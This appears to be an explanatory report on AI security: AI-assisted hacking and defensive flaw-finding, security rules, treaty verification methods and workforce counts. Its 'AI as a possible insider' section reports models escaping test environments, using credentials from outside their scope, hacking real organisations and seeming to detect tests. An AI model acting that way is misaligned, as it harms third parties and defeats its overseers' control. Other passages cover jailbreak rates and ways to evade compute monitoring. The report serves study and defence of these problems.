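The result also supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both models for cyber risk. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is direct evidence for the second criterion, because the models devised techniques and built or repaired their own tools. Irregular's tests on real software leave more doubt about whether the models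 meet the first.

Safeguards reduce but don't remove the danger from the public versions. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in its jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one through in eight tries. But a complete intrusion needs many such requests, and each one gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

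Reports of real attacks are increasing too. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, described an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a well-written phishing email to an autonomous break-in, so these reports don't establish that criminals can yet do what Astra did in the test.

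### Project Glasswing and the defenders' results

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public, to search their own code for flaws.

The best-known result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, while Firefox 150 fixed 271 found by Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271, so the gain was in speed and quantity.

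Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, the model found a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website.

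Anthropic applied the same approach to its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an essay of 30 November that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them, and that other companies using AI to search for flaws were finding them on a similar scale. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The total is a poor measure of how much safer Anthropic has become, because a trivial misconfiguration may count the same as a flaw that exposes the model weights. But these issues have been fixed, unlike most of the flaws AI has found elsewhere.

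By late May, independent security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

The gap between findings and fixes later widened. In November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which 217 were marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. The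 record probably undercounts fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, but even with ten times as many fixes, the vast majority of findings would remain unfixed.

Security expert Bruce Schneier distrusts the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic has not released the details and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The jump from 22 to 271 flaws found in Firefox does not settle the dispute, since Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time. A later test by Anthropic suggests that its strongest model has a modest advantage. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

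### Who gains first from the same skill

Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw and showing that somebody could exploit it. An attacker then needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to write a fix for every serious flaw, test it and get users to install it. But defenders usually have the source code, and a flaw is permanently gone once everyone has patched it. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, argues that defects are "finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all.

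Mozilla's later experience only partly supports him. Its engineer Brian Grinstead said in November that each round of searching had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of the previous version. Defenders and attackers who have found all the bugs they can with one model may therefore have to search again with the next.

Early access helps defenders only if they can fix the flaws they find. Mozilla and Anthropic own the code they searched and employ people to fix it. Companies scanning their own code with Claude Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while volunteers were still working through the first open-source reports. A hospital that runs old software has to wait for its supplier to release a fix, then find a time to install it.

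According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will cut the time it gives suppliers to fix serious flaws before it publishes them from 90 days to 30, because a second model may find the same flaw in the meantime. The change will start with flaws it reports in January 2027. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, will move to 30 days a year later. A short deadline puts pressure on slow suppliers, but if a supplier misses it, attackers get a description of a flaw they can still exploit. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

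The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. The institute found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Open models may also be much cheaper to run. The Decoder reports that a long test on one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is open but less capable.

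Companies and governments decide who gets the strongest closed models first. Anthropic offers the public Fable 5.2, which blocks requests for working attack code and for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). It reserves the less restricted Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations it has vetted. Vetting keeps out some criminals, but also small defenders who don't apply or don't qualify. A state can exclude whole countries. In June 2026 the US required a licence for releases to foreigners, and Anthropic took Fable offline for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Researchers at the University of Surrey responded by urging governments to negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Without such guarantees, defenders abroad could suddenly lose access to the models they use, while attackers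 could keep using any model they had downloaded.

### AI as a possible insider

Developers also have to consider that the attacker might be their own model. AI agents now write code and run experiments inside these companies, with access that outside hackers usually lack. Google DeepMind's approach, for example, treats a model as an untrusted insider. Alignment researchers try to make the model trustworthy and check whether it is, while security staff try to limit the harm if it is not.

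Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped test conditions, reached the internet and hacked organisations on their own, according to UK Tech News' *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the incidents a "serious reminder of the risks AI capabilities pose" and said AI needs strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the start.

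In the UK institute's July incident, agents acted against real people and organisations in ten test runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later evidence is mixed. In September the institute found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The newer model also expressed more suspicion that it was in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

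### A wider boundary for AI security

AI security involves protecting AI systems, protecting other people from attacks with or by AI and, now, using AI to protect ordinary software. Lahav and Nevo's "broad tent" includes this third task, but 80,000 Hours' list of jobs leaves it out.

Whether protecting the public from AI-assisted attackers counts as AI security depends partly on the purpose of the work. A Mozilla engineer who repairs a flaw that Claude found is providing that protection, but would probably call the work software maintenance. The work of organisations defending themselves against attacks overlaps just as much with ordinary information security. In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, repair flaws quickly, use stronger logins and keep tested backups. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

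## Security in AI rules and their verification

The NCSC can only give advice. Other public bodies have written security into rules for frontier developers, although most of these rules are voluntary or let developers choose their own level of protection. Governance also needs security engineers because some AI rules cannot be checked without them.

### What four sets of rules require

In the EU, the AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting this obligation. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure, to prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. ASIS International,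 an association of security managers, notes that the duties also cover physical security and insiders. "Adequate" is a loose standard, but the code narrows it a little, as signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art security unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with something less advanced (European Commission, 2025).

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories send it a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. From 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand information, get access to a model or recall it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company that refuses to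 sign the Code must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of protection. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets or their own cybersecurity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so the public may learn least about how the weights are protected.

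California's Attorney General enforces *California SB 53* (2025) and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law's definition of these includes the theft of a model's weights if death or bodily injury results. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside that definition, even though an early warning would be most useful then.

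The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with the government's early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk protect the developer's model while officials have access to it.

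The order rules out a licensing requirement and sets no penalty for developers that do not take part. This may not reassure developers much, since the government forced Anthropic to take Fable offline in the same month. Outsiders can do little to check how the scheme works because the White House kept the detailed framework private. Nolan (2026) reports critics' fear that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework.

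Three weeks later, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: technical controls on what models can do and how well they are aligned, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had disclosed incidents of that kind.

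The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single test method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so audits of different companies may be hard to compare. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, so a company that misses a deadline probably risks only embarrassment.

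### Two states and a limit on training

All four arrangements assume that the developer will give its own government or auditor a fairly honest account, an assumption rival states could not make about each other.

Suppose two states agree never to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs. Reaching that limit would take 10,000 NVIDIA A100 chips about a year at their published peak speed. Each state wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither will show foreign inspectors its weights, code or customers' data.

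*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the state under inspection the prover and the inspecting state the verifier. The verifier has to confirm that the declared training runs happened as described and obeyed the rule, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no secret data centres. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest check.

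In known data centres, verifiers can use logs, the chips' own security features and physical measurements. These technical tools help least with secret sites, for which Baker and colleagues look to intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The largest AI systems now need data centres that can draw a gigawatt or more (R&D World, 2026), and a site like that is hard to hide, but a cheater could spread its chips over many small sites.

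### Logs that stay with the prover

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes to record everything and inspect a small random sample. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The system would work roughly like this:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and compute a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record and does not reveal what is in it.
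2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover keeps the records.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must put the matching records into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. If the prover has changed a record, its hash no longer matches.
4. Those computers rerun the work, compare the results and give the verifier an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the record came from a permitted model.

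A small sample can be enough to detect false records. If one record in a thousand is false, an audit of 3,000 random records has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3000). Cankaya argues that this reverses the attacker's usual advantage, because a state that wants to cheat in secret has to escape detection every time.

The logs cover only what crosses a tapped cable. A cheater could run hidden work inside the data centre and smuggle the results out in permitted traffic, for example in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway meant to erase such hidden channels. The gateway is still a design, and the paper expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Tapping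 the cables between machines inside the data centre would reveal more, but those cables carry so much traffic that the verifier would probably have to sample it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that optical taps for this would add 0.2–1.5% to the cost of the data centre.

Verification can also produce false alarms. For example, a hash can fail to match because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every such fault as cheating, but if it accepts faults as an excuse, cheaters will claim them too. Cankaya wants the two states to agree in advance on how an investigation would escalate until it finds either error or malice.

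### Chips that report on their own software

Confidential computing, which RAND recommends for keeping weights encrypted while chips use them, can also let a distant inspector check what a chip is running. In this process, called attestation, the chip hashes the software it loads as it starts up, then signs a report of these hashes with a key that traces back to a secret built into the hardware. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If two states had approved a training program that stops at 10^26 operations, attestation could show that a chip had loaded exactly that program without revealing the data to the inspector.

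Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use this technology to convince customers that the companies cannot read their data. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve it, which most verification tools lack. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip.)

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program can be trusted, so somebody still has to examine the code, which the developer may want to keep secret. A person with physical access to the chip may also be able to extract its key and forge reports. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, raises this second problem for chips that report their location, and proposes recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. The method was up to 100% accurate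 in small tests.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. A Chinese inspector who relies on an American chip has to trust that neither the manufacturer nor the US government has put a back door in it, which is hard to prove by examining the chip. Cankaya therefore advises each state to distrust any chip it did not make at home. In his design, each side's own simple devices compute the same hashes, and the two sides compare results.

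### Seals and guards

Verification equipment is useless if somebody alters it after the inspectors leave. Tamper-evident seals and enclosures do not prevent tampering, but they should reveal it. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending confidential computing to a whole data centre and combining it with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that third parties could monitor.

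A state can buy the same seals and practise opening them until it leaves no trace. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that tampering by a highly capable state would leave evidence, and suggests keeping cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of varied backgrounds on site.

### What the power cable reveals

A chip's power use depends on what it is doing, and a verifier can measure it without trusting the chip. Gabriel Kulp, who runs the nonprofit Intelligence Security Laboratories, leads a MATS mentor group on "side channels", physical signals like this that reveal what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of other computing. Their classifier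 separated training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The most useful signal was a brief dip in power caused by the optimizer update, when the weights change in each training step.

They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways. The table gives the share of disguised training recordings that the classifier caught, as 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

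| Disguise | Classifier that had seen no disguises | Classifier that had seen the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in decoy work | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Training a small add-on to the model, mixed with decoy work | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, after adding a rule that looks for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

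The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. At 69%, a cheater would need more than three times as long to complete the same training run. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only four disguises on one chip, and a state would have years to develop others.

The chip's own sensors are a cheaper source because they need no new equipment. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari read nine of them once a second without slowing the chip. However, the operator's software reads the sensors, so a cheater can replay data from a permitted job. An external probe avoids that problem, but the verifier has to get it into the building and probably keep somebody there to guard it.

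The agreement limits the amount of computing, which is harder to measure than its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. The energy an operation takes depends on settings the operator controls, such as the number format and the voltage. If honest work could plausibly use anything from 80 to 100 units of energy, a cheater can do it with 80 and use the other 20 for hidden work.

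Kimpson and colleagues express the result as the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the chip's full capacity for the kind of work it declared. This ratio can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. On A100 chips, the worst-case bound was 1.16. That bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a cheating schedule they tested hid at least 0.41. If that held across a data centre of 10,000 chips, the operator could secretly do the work of about 4,100 chips and reach 10^26 operations in two and a half years. With all the extra checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059, and the same secret run would take about 17 years. A power meter is therefore much more useful alongside logs than on its own.

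Measurements may also reveal too much. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the choice of sub-networks alone. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They gave the decoder the exact choices, and inferring these from a physical signal would be harder. Still, a prover has good reason to fear that a sensitive enough probe could read its customers' messages, and may insist on one that records less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that such a probe could still work, since their classifier did almost as well after they cut the number of measurements 256-fold.

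### One field under two labels

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* puts "physical-layer verification" in the systems security track for winter 2027 and "the technical systems that make governance enforceable" in the policy and governance track. Kulp's group appears only under security, although MATS labels Kulp's own work both "AI Systems Security" and "Technical AI Governance". The group that Mauricio Baker co-leads appears under both tracks.

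Elsewhere, the same work is usually classed as governance. Gargiulo did the power-cable study at Pivotal Research, whose fellowship notice mentions only "safety and governance". Cankaya is on his institute's technical governance team, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published his and his colleagues' gateway design. Reuel, Bucknall and others also place security inside governance.

Like the reporting chip, this work serves governance but uses security skills, and programmes differ in whether they classify it by purpose or by skills. Kulp's group looks for people who know chip architecture, cryptography or experimental physics. Baker's group, which offers "technical projects for verifying AI treaties" in the governance track, has no hard requirements, according to MATS, but values knowledge of governance and clear writing.

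Kulp's experiments are also equally useful to attackers and inspectors. According to an earlier description on the MATS site, the group aimed to extract prompts, answers or weights from a chip through its radio emissions, power use or sound. The current description adds compliance monitoring, which needs much the same equipment.

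## How many people work in each stream

Nobody has a firm headcount for the three streams, partly because organisations classify the same work differently. MATS classes Kulp's experiments as security work, for example, while most other organisations would class them as governance. There is also no professional body or statistics office that keeps a register of people who work on AI safety. The available figures come from individuals who list the organisations they know of, estimate how many people at each one work on AI safety, and add up the estimates. They usually count in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one.

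### An estimate of 1,100 people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) seems to be the most detailed public count. In September 2025 it estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs in each, based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, including 67 that were still active, with 604 FTEs. The non-technical total is 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, but the published list names only 45 of these, with 489 FTEs.

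McAleese gave each organisation a single category. Adding up the active entries by category gives these totals:

| Side | Category | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Mixed research | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) |
| Technical | Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29) |
| Technical | Evaluations of models | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) |
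| Technical | Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Technical | AI security | 21 | Palisade Research (6), Realm Labs (6) |
| Technical | Other | 89 | David Krueger's group (15) |
| Non-technical | Governance | 223 | European AI Office (50), GovAI (40) |
| Non-technical | Research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Non-technical | Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
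| Non-technical | Other | 26 | Epoch AI (20) |

This scheme treats security as a small technical category rather than a stream, with five organisations and 3.5% of the technical FTEs. The category leaves out a lot of security work because each organisation gets only one label. All 50 technical staff at the UK institute count as evaluators, though some of them break safeguards or build simulated networks to hack. McAleese puts research on jailbreaks and adversarial robustness under mixed research. The published lists also omit RAND, Irregular and the SL5 Task Force, which together did much of the work described above on protecting weights and measuring hacking ability.

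The non-technical half includes people outside governance, such as campaigners at Pause AI and 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a funder. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have ten full-time equivalents in this half, while Anthropic has no entry.

### How fast the numbers are growing

McAleese fitted curves to the yearly totals and got annual growth of 21% for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. At those rates, technical FTEs would double in just over three and a half years and non-technical FTEs in just over two and a half. The 30% figure is loose because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data, which implies a percentage growth rate that falls every year.

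The technical growth rate is probably too low because the model inflates headcounts in the early years. It gives every organisation its 2025 headcount from the year of its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The total jumps from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016 only because five groups founded in 2016 enter at their 2025 size. One reader who was in the field then guessed that at most 30 people were doing such work in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his own figure was too high.

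Comparing the 2022 and 2025 estimates directly gives growth of 26% a year for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. This comparison overstates growth, since some of the increase comes from organisations that McAleese had not listed before. He also cites Google Scholar, where 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so some may have relabelled what they were already doing.

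### What the count misses

Readers mostly objected that the numbers were too low. One noticed that each new version of the estimate raised the figures for past years as well as the present. The estimate for 2016 rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps finding people who have been in the field for years, there must be others he hasn't found, and the true number today could be 50 to 100% higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

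McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed the model. The old model started each organisation with one person and added staff steadily, while the new one uses the current headcount throughout. Part of the upward revision therefore comes from the change of model, not from counting people who had been missed, which weakens the reader's case for a range of 50 to 100%. There are other reasons to think the count is low, though.

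The figures for the large companies surprised several readers. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. McAleese said he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepted that this might be an underestimate, and that the many other employees who sometimes work on safety could add up to a significant number.

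A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 on the list. The same researcher objected that McAleese had counted employees of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who do the same work under another name and many Chinese groups. McAleese agreed that he was using those employees as a proxy for the field. Some entries are too high, however. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and McAleese offered to lower the number. He also removed a duplicate entry for Apart Research.

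80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes the same point about branding and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment alone is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. Neither provides a checkable list. Their estimates may not contradict McAleese's much, because including unbranded academics and company staff could plausibly double or triple his total.

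Earlier counts were just as uncertain. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?*, published in January 2023, estimated 400 FTEs with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, based on about two days' work. The estimate had been 300 until the month before, and the increase came from better counting. McAleese gives no interval, but one for his figures should be about as wide.

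There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. Todd mentions newer estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) but had not published. Extending McAleese's growth rates to December 2026 would give about 760 technical and 690 non-technical FTEs. The true increase may well be larger. Research fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, and Anthropic recently moved at least 100 employees to safety and security work, more than twice the 40 technical staff McAleese lists for the whole company.

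### Counting security on its own

In January 2026, Chaver separately counted the people working on security, also by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each had contributed. The count excludes work that depends mainly on machine-learning research, such as interpretability. Chaver's shortlist contains the problems that most need more people.

| Area of work | Contributors | On the shortlist? |
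|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 | Yes |
| Preventing sabotage of models during development | 30–50 | Yes |
| Controlling who may use models and chips | 2–10 | Yes |
| Verifying how computing power is used | 20–30 | Yes |
| Getting work safely out of untrusted AI systems | 5–15 | Yes |
| Detecting and stopping models that run without permission | 1–5 | Yes |
| Attacking models to test them (red-teaming) | 200 | No |
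| Measuring models' hacking ability | 70–80 | No |
| Recognising and reporting AI-driven attacks | 5–10 | No |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | No |
| Securing code that AI systems write | 120–150 | No |
| Showing where images, documents and other content came from | 150–200 | No |

Between 88 and 150 people work in the shortlisted areas, and Chaver puts the total at about 120. Many have other duties, so the full-time equivalent is "probably something like 40-60". Another 695 to 840 people work in the remaining areas, many of them at government agencies and security firms such as DARPA and Trail of Bits. Few of those people would describe themselves as working on AI safety.

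Chaver warns that the count probably misses independent and unpublished research. The smallest areas have so few people that one new team could double the number. For instance, only one to five people had worked on stopping models that run without permission, and the incidents of 2026 have probably drawn more people to it since January.

### What employers advertise for

Security looks much bigger in job advertisements than in any of these headcounts. Between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Each posting is labelled with one or more of the main skills it requires. "Research" is the most common label, on 43% of postings, followed by "policy" on 24.4%. "Information security" appears on 683 postings, or 18.7%.

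The table separates out the postings from six AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek) and from universities.

| Employer | All postings | With the security label | Security postings that also ask for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 314 (48.7%) | 52 (17%) |
| Universities | 229 | 45 (19.7%) | 32 (71%) |
| Everyone else | 2,780 | 324 (11.7%) | 108 (33%) |
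| Total | 3,654 | 683 (18.7%) | 192 (28%) |

The six companies published 18% of all the postings but 46% of the security ones. Anthropic published a large part of the six companies' postings, but it doesn't explain their high share of security postings, since the security label appears on 45.5% of its postings and about 51% of those from the other five. Information security is the companies' most common label, ahead of software engineering (39.2%) and research (37.1%).

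One in six of the companies' security postings lists research as a main skill, while 41% ask for software engineering. Much of the demand is therefore for engineers who defend a company, for example by controlling access to its servers or watching its network for intruders, and much less is for people who would investigate new defences and publish the results. Across the whole job board, 192 postings in three years combined security with research, or about five a month.

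The commercial share of security hiring may be higher than 46%. "Everyone else" includes many small private companies as well as governments and charities, and some of those companies sell security products.

Job advertisements are a poor guide to the number of people employed. An organisation with 100 staff who each stay for two years has to fill about 50 jobs a year, while one of the same size whose staff stay for five years has to fill 20. Some employers also hire several people from one posting, and others post the same job more than once. In its study of American AI developers, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore used job postings to measure demand and employees' online profiles to measure the size of the workforce (CSET, 2026). Nobody seems to have done the same for AI safety.

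The UK's AI Security Institute illustrates the gap between the two measures. McAleese counts 75 FTEs there, 50 technical and 25 non-technical, while the institute accounts for 215 postings on the board. Some of these were probably repeats or replacements, but an employer with 75 relevant staff would be very unlikely to need so many, which is some evidence that his count is low.

The board also reflects one organisation's judgement. 80,000 Hours aims to list only roles that can contribute to a career spent reducing the largest risks from AI (*Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 2025). It admits that it is surely wrong about some of them, and that as a nonprofit it may miss good jobs in other sectors. Its average number of AI postings rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 in 2024, partly because its staff got better at finding them. Employers also often fill senior jobs without advertising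 them.

This selection affects the 48.7% most. 80,000 Hours leaves out company jobs that it doesn't expect to reduce risk, which presumably include most sales jobs and many of the engineering jobs that make models more capable. Security jobs qualify fairly easily because security engineers guard the model weights. The figure is therefore security's share of the company jobs that 80,000 Hours considers useful, and its share of all hiring at these companies must be far lower.

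The labels are also coarse. They record only the most important skills, so a posting without the research label may still involve some research. The security label can cover an engineer who designs hardware protection for weights, a manager of a security product at Google and an analyst who reads alerts from staff laptops. The contrast between companies and universities is large enough that it would hold even with a fair amount of mislabelling, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

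### With and without company security staff

The size of the AI security stream depends more on whether it includes developers' own security engineers than on any of these errors. McAleese's five security firms have 21 FTEs and Chaver's shortlist has 40 to 60, with some overlap. On these counts, security is about 2 to 5% of a field of 1,100.

The number of security staff inside the companies is not public, but in the May 2025 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic said that meeting its Level 3 security standard would take "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and related work. At a company of 3,000 people, about the size of OpenAI in 2025, that would be 150 to 300 people. Three developers of that size would employ 450 to 900 such people, comparable to McAleese's estimate for the whole of technical AI safety. Adding them to both the shortlist and the field total would raise security's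 share from a few per cent to between 30 and 47%.

This is only an illustration, because the 5–10% figure was an expectation about one security standard, "security-adjacent" could cover many jobs, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* has since replaced the version that contained that figure.

The case for leaving these engineers out is that most of them do the same work as their counterparts at a bank. They protect payroll, customer records and laptops, and the company would need them even if its models were harmless. McAleese similarly counts only the teams that work on safety full-time when he estimates the size of alignment. If the security count included all security engineers, a fair comparison would require the alignment count to include the many employees who make models more reliable for customers.

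A count of AI security workers that leaves out ordinary security engineers would suggest that almost nobody is guarding model weights. The weights are on the same network as everything else, and these engineers build and run most of the protection that RAND recommends up to Security Level 3 (SL3). They would have to stop a criminal group that tried to steal a model today.

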